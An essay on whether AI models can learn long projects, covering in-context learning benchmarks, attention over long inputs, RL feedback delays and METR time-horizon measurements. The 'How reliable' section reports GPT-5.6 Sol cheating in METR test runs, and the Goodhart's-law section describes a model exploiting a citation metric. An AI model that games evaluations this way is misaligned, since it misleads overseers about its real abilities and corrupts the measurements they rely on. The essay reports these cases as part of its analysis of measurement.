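More thinking helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal when it had only its notes, but hardly at all when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also benefited from keeping its reasoning, solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building an agent system around it, although the two figures come from different test conditions.

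So the early scores partly measured poor memory. But GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with notes alone, which suggests the models had also become much better at learning the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter to score 100%, and that the winner of the foundation's own contest, an entry that can run offline, scored 72.56%.

With its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes described each game in a shorthand it made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a route-finding program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

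This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something new from very little experience. However, the games are small and their rules never change. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Developers can also practise on the public games and make more like them, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles.

Several smaller models still do very badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. In-context learning therefore doesn't remove the need for training data. A model needs a lot of general training before it can learn a particular game from a few moves.

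### Do long inputs defeat attention?

Some sceptics argue that in-context learning can't work for projects that last months, because attention would be spread over too many tokens. A token's attention weights over the earlier tokens must add up to 1, so with N tokens in the input, each gets 1/N on average. The sceptics therefore expect the important tokens to get too little attention as the input grows.

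The average does fall, but the important tokens don't have to get an average share. Suppose one token is relevant and scores g points higher than each of the others. Its share of the attention is:

share = e^g / (e^g + N − 1)

| Tokens in the input | Share with a lead of 10 | Share with a lead of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 128,000 | 15% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 96% |

Dilution makes long inputs harder to use, but it doesn't set a limit on their length. It is a serious problem if the lead stays fixed. However, the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input 1,000 times longer needs a lead only about 7 points larger. Training can teach a model to score relevant tokens more sharply, and some designs use only a selection of the earlier tokens.

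Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. If a project folder contains 20 drafts of the same plan, all 20 may score far above the irrelevant tokens, but that lead doesn't help the model identify the current draft.

Sceptics often cite GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model whose accuracy fell to about 60% on simple recall tasks with 128,000 tokens of input. Mikhail Doroshenko's April 2026 newsletter lists scores that appear to be GPT-5.5's. The model scored 74.0 on a test that asks for one of eight very similar items in a long conversation, and 58.5 on a test of finding connections in a network described in more than 128,000 tokens. Long inputs still caused many errors, but the exact improvement over that year is unclear because the tests differed from GPT-4.1's.

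Dou and colleagues also found that every model they examined did worse as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. Length may not be the only cause, because longer documents can come with harder questions.

Even a model that could read a million-token context window perfectly would fill it quickly. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem each wrote about 40 tokens a second, or a million tokens in seven hours. Over the whole 88 hours, each agent would have to discard or summarise its history about 12 times.

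Each summary can lose details. If every round of compaction kept a given detail with a probability of 90%, only 28% of details would survive 12 rounds. A good summary keeps the important details more reliably than that, as GPT-6 Astra's results with compaction suggest. This is harder when nobody knows yet which details are important. For example, an odd measurement on the first day of a project may seem unimportant until a second one turns up weeks later.

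### Do models improve with experience?

Whatever a model learns in a session is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. The simplest way to keep it is to include the conversation, or notes from it, in the next session's input.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning in context makes models better at a job. In one task, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A model that remembers these details from earlier questions can answer later ones with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks include repairing a single codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses.

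Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If a model scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the input, gained 25.4%.

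GPT-5.4 didn't do better overall with special memory software than with its full history. It gained 20.1% with the full history and 20.2% with Mem0, a program that extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones. With ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, it gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run. It gained 7.8% with a notepad that it updated itself.

Some systems held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Others learned quickly but lost the benefit when conditions changed. On a set of medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that the studies contained a learnable pattern.

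These results may already be out of date, because Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists the same 12 systems and none of them uses a model newer than April 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores were still below 1% that spring.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested in-context learning on machine-learning research, using newer models. They gave five AI agents sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started afresh every time.

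Experience made all five agents faster. With a quarter of the time gone, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better, by 7.6 points, and the other four finished within a point of their inexperienced copies. The two strongest agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with experience. Qin and colleagues suggest that strong models have less room to improve because they already find good solutions without help.

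The experienced agents gained mostly by producing a first working solution sooner, and they didn't improve their solutions any faster than the others after that. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues replaced the saved history with cards on which agents had recorded each finding, the evidence for it and when it applied. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, cards from an unrelated set of problems improved the final results about as much as relevant cards did. Very specific cards once led Sonnet to stick with a weaker kind of forecasting model.

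Half an hour and five problems are very little compared with a research career. The benefit of experience tended to be larger for later problems on the artificial data sets, so it might be larger still in longer sequences. Most of the comparisons also use only a single pair of runs.

### Putting the lessons into the weights

A developer could make what a model learns last by training it on what it has experienced. The main danger is that the model forgets other things. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Ordinary training of all the weights reduced its score on those questions by 89%. When the researchers instead updated only the small part of a specially designed memory that the new facts used most, the model learned the facts just as well and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

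In replay, an older remedy, the developer mixes past examples into the new training data so that updates that damage old skills raise the error. This takes more compute. It also works only if the old data is available, and a customer who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data.

Models can also train on notes they write themselves. Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model read a passage, write down what followed from it and train on those notes. They used RL to teach it which notes were useful. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

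On-policy self-distillation is meant to move what a model learns from its input into its weights. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked example or some feedback in its input. The student attempts the task, the teacher rates how likely each of the student's tokens is, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Because the student trains on its own writing, the updates disturb its other skills less than copying somebody else's text would. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in early 2026 that models trained this way learned new tasks better and forgot much less than models trained by ordinary imitation.

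A model can even update some of its weights while it reads. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built a model with 3 billion parameters that keeps training on its input, so it doesn't have to attend to every earlier token. Its performance improved with longer inputs as much as that of a model with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on inputs of 128,000 tokens. This makes long inputs more practical, but doesn't by itself show that a model can learn a job over several months.

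These experiments used much smaller models than those leading ARC-AGI-3. Continual Learning Bench doesn't yet include any method that changes weights, so it can't show whether such methods would do better than a saved conversation.

### Can a model learn a job this way?

In his article for Forethought, Davidson points out that in-context learning is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch. He lists it as one of four routes to human-level sample efficiency, along with better training algorithms, synthetic data and entirely new approaches, and expects some combination of them to work. He thinks in-context learning will need one major change. The context would be a list of "thoughts" instead of a list of words. These thoughts would be internal representations that the model could build up and combine as it learned on the job.

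GPT-6 Astra scored higher when its reasoning was kept, which fits this view to some extent. A model's brief notes omit much of what it has worked out. But the hidden reasoning may still consist of ordinary words, in which case good results don't depend on the change Davidson expects.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. For example, he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor". He still expects rapid progress, because he thinks AI can get better at AI research first and then find the missing abilities. Davidson and Patel therefore disagree more about how much in-context learning can already do than about the future.

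Patel suggests measuring progress by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and says people are much quicker. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had already needed fewer actions than the median person who completed a level. Patel may still be right about commercial video games, which take many hours and often require fast reactions.

Video editing also differs from a puzzle game because a good editor learns from months of corrections which jokes the presenter likes and when a pause is too long. An editor's instructions might fit on a few pages, and a current model could read them in seconds. But at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a full-time job involves about 4 million words a year, before counting any video. A model would have to keep the useful lessons from all of that and drop the outdated ones. The systems on Continual Learning Bench did this poorly over a few dozen database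 questions. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of those tasks, which may soon show how much better people do.

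## How do long tasks and slow feedback limit training?

A long research project may not produce a clear result for months. This delay makes reinforcement learning harder because the model can finish only a few attempts in the time available, and a single score has to serve as feedback on thousands of steps.

### Waiting for each result

RL improves a model through successive updates, and each round of attempts has to wait for the results of the one before. As an illustration, suppose that waiting for results is the only thing that takes time:

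| Wait for each result | Time for 100 successive updates |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 17 hours |
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 1 week | Almost 2 years |
| 3 months | 25 years |

A hundred updates is few compared with the 550 or so needed to train Sun and colleagues' small model on new programming puzzles. At three months per update, 550 updates would take almost 140 years.

A company can run many attempts in parallel. A thousand copies of a model working on three-month projects would collect 250 years of experience every quarter, and an update based on a thousand results is much more reliable than one based on a single result. But the error in the update shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts make it ten times smaller. Once it is clear which way to adjust the weights, extra copies add little, and the company still gets only four updates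 a year.

It could also start a new batch every day. After the first three months, results would arrive and the model could update daily. But each result would come from a version of the model about 90 updates old. The current model may have stopped making that version's mistakes and started making others. Training algorithms can correct for small differences between versions, but the correction becomes unreliable as the differences grow.

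Each parallel attempt also needs its own resources. Copying a software project a thousand times is easy, but no company could afford a thousand frontier pretraining runs at once.

### Dividing one score among many steps

The second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which steps contributed to the result. GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones within an attempt. It gives every token in the attempt the same credit, so if a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, training makes that detour more likely. Over many attempts this tends to correct itself, because pointless detours appear more often in failed attempts.

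A simple example shows how many attempts that can take. Suppose a project consists of n choices between two options. One option adds a point to the final score and the other subtracts a point, but the learner sees only the total. To judge one choice, it compares the average score of the attempts that went one way with the average of those that went the other way. The true difference is 2 points. The other n − 1 choices add random variation, with a standard deviation of √(n − 1) per attempt. With m attempts split evenly, the standard error of the difference is 2√((n − 1)/m). For the difference to be twice its standard error:

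2 = 2 × 2√((n − 1)/m), so m = 4(n − 1)

A project with 10 choices needs 36 attempts, and one with 1,000 choices needs about 4,000. Each attempt at the larger project is also a hundred times longer, so the total work grows from 360 choices to about 4 million. If the learner saw the points for each choice immediately, it would only have to try each option once.

This exaggerates the problem for a trained model, which already avoids most bad choices. In real projects, a few choices also tend to matter much more than the rest, so those choices are easier to detect.

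### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra built this problem into a forecast in 2020. Her report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. One of the inputs was the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to its weights made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, the amount of experience a person would have in that time. The estimate took the form:

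training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon in seconds × number of samples

If the other two quantities stay the same, lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 30 million. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, and this range contributed a lot to the spread of the forecast.

A long task can have a short effective horizon if feedback comes often. In pretraining, for example, a model gets feedback on every token, even when it reads a 500-page book. Cotra later gave more weight to short horizons, and in 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that AI might not need long-horizon training to automate much of AI research, where code provides quick feedback.

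### How much can a model learn from one result?

Toby Ord looks at the same problem in terms of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that in pretraining, a model learns up to 16 bits from each token at first, and about 3 bits once it can predict most of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive at most one bit. Ord guesses that an attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two requires about a million tokens, which would give RL about a three-millionth of the information per token that pretraining provides.

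One bit is the maximum, and a model receives it only if it succeeds half the time. If p is the chance of success, the average information from a result is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result contains an average of 0.08 bits of information at a success rate of 1%, and 0.01 bits at one in a thousand. RL gets fewer results for the same computation, and Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that people usually overlook the other half of the problem, which is that each result also contains much less information for most of training. Ord cites the software developer Steve Newman, who points out that a model practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback a month.

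Ord points out several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less. Much of the information in web text is also worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Partial credit could supply more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

Ord checks the pretraining figure by estimating that GPT-4's weights could hold about 3 bits for each token of its training data. More recent models have much less room per token. Llama 3 70B can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token, so it can't have kept 3 bits from each. At 0.07 bits per token, pretraining's advantage over a million-token RL attempt is at most about 70,000-fold, which is still very large.

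Search can also provide more feedback per attempt. AlphaZero learned from the result of each game and from its search, which gave it detailed feedback on every turn. However, this requires a simulator in which the system can search ahead.

In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL training needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. He thought that low information efficiency might help to explain this. A critic replied that a constant disadvantage, however large, raises the computation needed for every level of performance but doesn't reduce the gain from multiplying that computation further. The gain would shrink only if RL became less efficient during training. Ord answered that this does happen to some extent, because attempts get longer as training goes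 on, but agreed that it couldn't explain the whole effect.

RL has since helped models solve famous mathematical problems, so its inefficiency hasn't stopped them from becoming highly skilled. In his essay, Ord had already expected RL to produce deep skill in the areas companies train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Epoch AI found some support for this when it looked for a speed-up in AI progress, because the three measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy. However, the model that Surge AI trained on office work also got better at software engineering.

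### Does a months-long project need months-long examples?

Another 2025 argument, a response to *AI 2027*, is about examples rather than scores. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its *Timelines Forecast* predicted when companies would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. All its model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years.

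The critic argued that such a system would have to work reliably on projects lasting about six months, and estimated how much it would have to read:

| Material in a six-month project | Critic's estimate in tokens |
|---|---|
| Research papers | 450,000 |
| Code | 200,000 |
| Logs of experiments | 1,200,000 |
| Feedback from people | 510,000 |
| Total | 2,360,000 |

The critic assumed that summaries could halve the total to about a million tokens. But the estimate contains arithmetic mistakes, and the critic's assumptions give about 3.3 million tokens before summarising. Either way, a model can't attend equally to everything and has to learn what to look up, summarise or ignore.

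The critic thinks a model can learn to run a long project only from long examples. Training it on short tasks would be like training it on three-word phrases and expecting it to write a coherent page. A collection of research papers shows what a good paper looks like, but the model would also need the experiments, drafts and criticism that led to each one. Almost no public records contain all of this. The critic also rejects synthetic data, because models can't yet do the work that the data would have to demonstrate. Companies would therefore have to record people doing whole projects.

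The critic estimated that this would delay AI by a few years to several decades. The estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws values for several uncertain quantities, including how many recordings a model needs, whether companies can use their old project files, how good the recorded work must be, and whether six-month recordings would help with even longer projects. Nobody has measured most of these, so the estimate depends largely on the critic's guesses.

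The time needed to collect training data depends mostly on how many recordings a model needs. By the critic's account, AI 2027 assumes that companies would pay 20,000 people to record themselves. If each person finishes one six-month project at a time, they produce 40,000 recordings a year. Collecting 2,000 recordings, about the number of tasks in Mercor's experiment, would take six months, the length of one project. Collecting 100,000 would take two and a half years, and collecting a million would take 25. If each project took a team of five, the first 2,000 would still take six months, but the two larger collections would take five times as long.

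### What METR's measurements show

If models needed training examples as long as the tasks themselves, progress on long tasks should have slowed once the tasks became longer than the available examples. METR has measured that progress since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is:

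chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the parts of a long task must be connected. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system counts as one long task because each repair reveals a new problem.

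| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

The GPT-6 Astra figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

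The pace has increased over time. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, and *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on LessWrong, had already reported growth at about that rate. It attributed the speed to companies rapidly increasing their RL spending, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 once RL made up a large share of their computing. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

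Cotra predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, or about one work week (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### How reliable are the longest measurements?

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any one model. In its January task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Having so few long tasks also widens the margins of error. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

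Cheating makes the results even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail.

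Tests with longer tasks may soon take too long to build, a problem METR's Joel Becker raised in a talk for AI Engineer. At the current pace, time horizons would reach about 1,280 hours in 18 months. A person working full-time would need eight months to do one task of that length, and the horizon would more than quadruple in that time.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's standard tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with complete instructions and a clear test for success. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be.

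OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents perform on the company's own research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

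Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below a work week, but the increase implies that the horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than the benchmark trend. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each month.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An estimate based on benchmarks is about 27 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

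Naam is right that METR's horizons don't measure how long a job a company can hand over to an agent. Part of the difference may come from what the companies count, since a person may step in to help an agent that would have finished alone. Reliability may also be improving more slowly than the ability to finish a task half the time, which would explain why the two calculations give such different growth rates.

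Models did poorly on new METR tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Did horizons grow without whole-project recordings?

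AI models probably learned to complete longer tasks without training on recordings of long projects, at least up to tasks of about a week. Companies don't publish all their training data, so some may have such recordings. But the known sources of training data are mainly shorter tasks and trajectories that models produced themselves, and the length of tasks that models can complete has kept growing through several doublings.

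METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests how training on short tasks could help AI agents complete long ones. Agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, because 0.99 to the power 69 is about one half. If training only on short tasks cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the agent has an even chance of finishing 693 steps, a tenfold increase in the length of task it can complete.

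Random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third of them and always failed another third. If random mistakes caused all the failures, nearly every task would have had a mix of successes and failures. So GPT-5 also lacked skills that some of the tasks required, and a more careful version of it would still fail those tasks.

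The evidence therefore counts against the strong claim that a model needs training examples as long as the task, at least for software work with a clear test. But six-month projects are about 25 times longer than the current horizon, and they may require skills that hardly matter in a week-long project, such as noticing that the original plan no longer makes sense.

### Working time and waiting time

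METR's time horizons measure how long a person works on a task and exclude time spent waiting for results. Checking whether a drug's benefits last for a year may take only a few days of work, and a faster model can shorten that work, but the answer will still take at least a year.

The time for one attempt is roughly:

attempt time = human working time / AI's speed advantage + waiting time

METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If an AI works five times as fast as people, a project that takes them 1,000 hours takes the AI 200 hours, or about eight days. If each attempt can be tested immediately, 100 successive attempts take 2.3 years. If each result comes three months after the work ends, they take 27 years. An infinitely fast AI would reduce the first total to zero but the second only to 25 years, which is the time spent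 waiting for results.

Most of METR's tasks have automatic tests that return results quickly. The rapidly growing time horizons measured on these tasks are good evidence about long tasks, but very weak evidence about tasks with slow feedback.

### Getting feedback sooner

A developer can split a long project into parts and test each one. For example, an agent building a web browser can get separate scores for displaying text, loading pages and running scripts. This works well when engineers can specify in advance how the parts should fit together, but badly when they discover this only by building the whole thing. Every part may pass its own test and the browser may still be too slow to use. In research, people may not know what the parts are until the project is nearly finished.

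With partial credit, a model still trains on the whole project but also earns rewards for intermediate steps. This let Sun and colleagues' model begin to make progress on puzzles it had always failed. But scores for intermediate steps can be misleading, because a model rewarded for each experiment it runs will run many, including pointless ones.

An important step may even look worthless at the time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson credits Joseph-Louis Lagrange with first asking how the symmetries of algebraic expressions relate to finding a formula for fifth-degree equations. Lagrange didn't solve the problem, and few mathematicians cared much about it then. About fifty years later, Abel and Galois built on the idea. A score based on progress towards a formula would have given his work almost no credit.

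Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. AI developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate how a much larger model would do. But the best method at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Suppose method A gives a loss of 3.0 in a small test and improves by 5% with each tenfold increase in computing, while method B starts at 3.1 and improves by 6%. With 10,000 times the computing, A reaches 2.44 and B reaches 2.42. Testing at several sizes would reveal the difference in slopes, unless a method's behaviour changes only in models larger than those tested. Some questions, such as whether a drug is safe after ten years of use, can't be answered by a smaller experiment.

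The most general method is to train a second model as a judge, which estimates the final result before it arrives. The judge can also divide credit between steps by estimating the chance of success after each one. For example, suppose the estimate starts at 30%, rises to 55% when the agent finds the cause of a bug, falls to 40% after a clumsy repair and ends at 100%. The changes of +25, −15 and +60 points add up to the total gain of 70 points, and from the −15 the agent can learn that the repair was a mistake even though the project succeeded.

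However, the judge also needs training data. Slow fields have few completed projects to train it on, which is the original problem again. A judge trained on experts' opinions instead will repeat their mistakes, as one trained on the academy's decisions would have rejected Galois's work.

When good research plans are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can reward mostly bad ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are worth pursuing, and a judge approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. It approves 9 good plans and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the plans it approves are good. If it wrongly approved just 1% of bad plans, nearly half of the plans it approved would be good. But to confirm an error rate that low, the developer would need several hundred bad plans with known outcomes.

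## Does AI research itself supply enough data and feedback?

An AI company can collect research plans with known outcomes more easily than almost any other organisation. Its experiments run on its own chips, and each one can leave a record of the code, settings and score. These records include the failures that published papers leave out, and they accumulate faster as researchers hand more work to agents. Patel cites the companies' own figures on this shift to agents. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

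A record is much more useful for training if the company can tell whether the work in it was any good. A computer can check this within minutes for some parts of AI research, but for others even the researchers may not know for years.

### Which parts of AI research can a computer check?

| Part of the work | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Tests, or a known result to reproduce | Whether other people can maintain the code |
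| Small training experiments | Loss or benchmark score | Luck, and changes in behaviour at larger scale |
| Filtering training data | Scores of small models trained on the filtered text | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover |
| Large training runs | Loss during the run, benchmarks afterwards | How well a different recipe would have done |
| Choosing a direction | Experts' opinions, then results months later | What the rejected directions would have yielded |
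| New paradigms | Often only tests designed for the old methods | The promise of a method that starts out worse |

Models have improved fastest at the first kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in two years, models went from fixing a few per cent of the bugs in a standard software benchmark to saturating it. On CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later.

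A small training experiment also produces a score, but the score is noisy. Two runs with the same settings end with slightly different losses, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 0.005, and a new idea lowers the loss by δ = 0.002. With m runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/m). For the improvement to be twice its standard error:

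m = 8σ²/δ² = 50

One hundred 10-minute runs take about 17 hours on a single chip, which costs a large company almost nothing. But companies can't repeat a frontier training run a hundred times, so they can't check such a small improvement directly at full scale.

The later training of a small model falls in between. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained a model called Luna in this way on its own, after being given a fairly vague prompt.

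A developer can test data filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their scores, but the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. A filter that removes poetry might raise scores in mathematics and science, and the developer wouldn't notice the damage unless one of the benchmarks covered poetry.

It's harder to say how much AI already chooses the direction of research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That percentage depends on how the company counts decisions. If every choice counts equally, an agent that picks a thousand small experiments to run makes a thousand times as many decisions as whoever chose to start the project.

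New paradigms can score badly at first on existing measures. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks did worse than rival methods on many standard tasks, and overtook them only when researchers had more data and faster chips. An automated research system that kept only what improved short-term scores would probably have dropped neural networks.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel argues that the parts of research that are hard to check matter less in AI than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so the idea of group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use a recipe that nobody can explain. According to Patel, deep learning has needed little new theory in the last 15 years. An AI that tests thousands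 of ideas and keeps the ones that work would therefore be more valuable to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers already knew that attention made it easier to pass information across long texts and to do more of the training in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the invention mostly combined known ideas, and AI has recently been very good at doing that in mathematics.

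It's easy to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together in the transformer, but someone looking for it in 2015 would have had many other techniques to choose from. If there were 50, and a good design combined four of them, there would be 230,300 combinations to try. At 100 chip-hours each, trying them all would take 23 million chip-hours, or $46 million at $2 an hour. No company would have paid for such a search in 2015, but Anthropic now spends more than $46 million on computing and infrastructure in half a day. A researcher with enough taste to rule out 99% of the combinations in advance would reduce the cost to under half a million dollars.

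Patel is right that a company can replace some research taste with computing power if small tests can show which ideas work. This substitution fails for ideas that work only in a very large model or only after a year of fixes.

Patel also thinks that AI research has good general measures of progress. The loss on held-out text is the obvious one for pretraining. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or how soon an AI that has read only texts from before 1700 works out general relativity. Improvements found on one measure also tend to help on other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation and debugged the first reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and both turned out to be useful for many other things.

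### Who defines the measure?

Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel on X, thinks this skips the hard part, which is defining a metric that a model can't exploit. The danger is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For example, a company that scores research reports partly by the number of relevant papers they cite might get a model that cites everything remotely related to the subject. Wu argues that good metrics depend on data and environments, that making them is "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that mistakes are expensive to fix later.

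In the follow-up discussion, Patel answers that the general measures already exist and that machine-learning researchers can make the data without being experts in any other field. Patel points out that the pretraining data in the experiment with Jerry Han had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which required a lawyer or a chemist.

That is a good reply for pretraining, but the experiment partly supports Wu, because it relied on benchmarks that other people had designed. A company that judged its models by the loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

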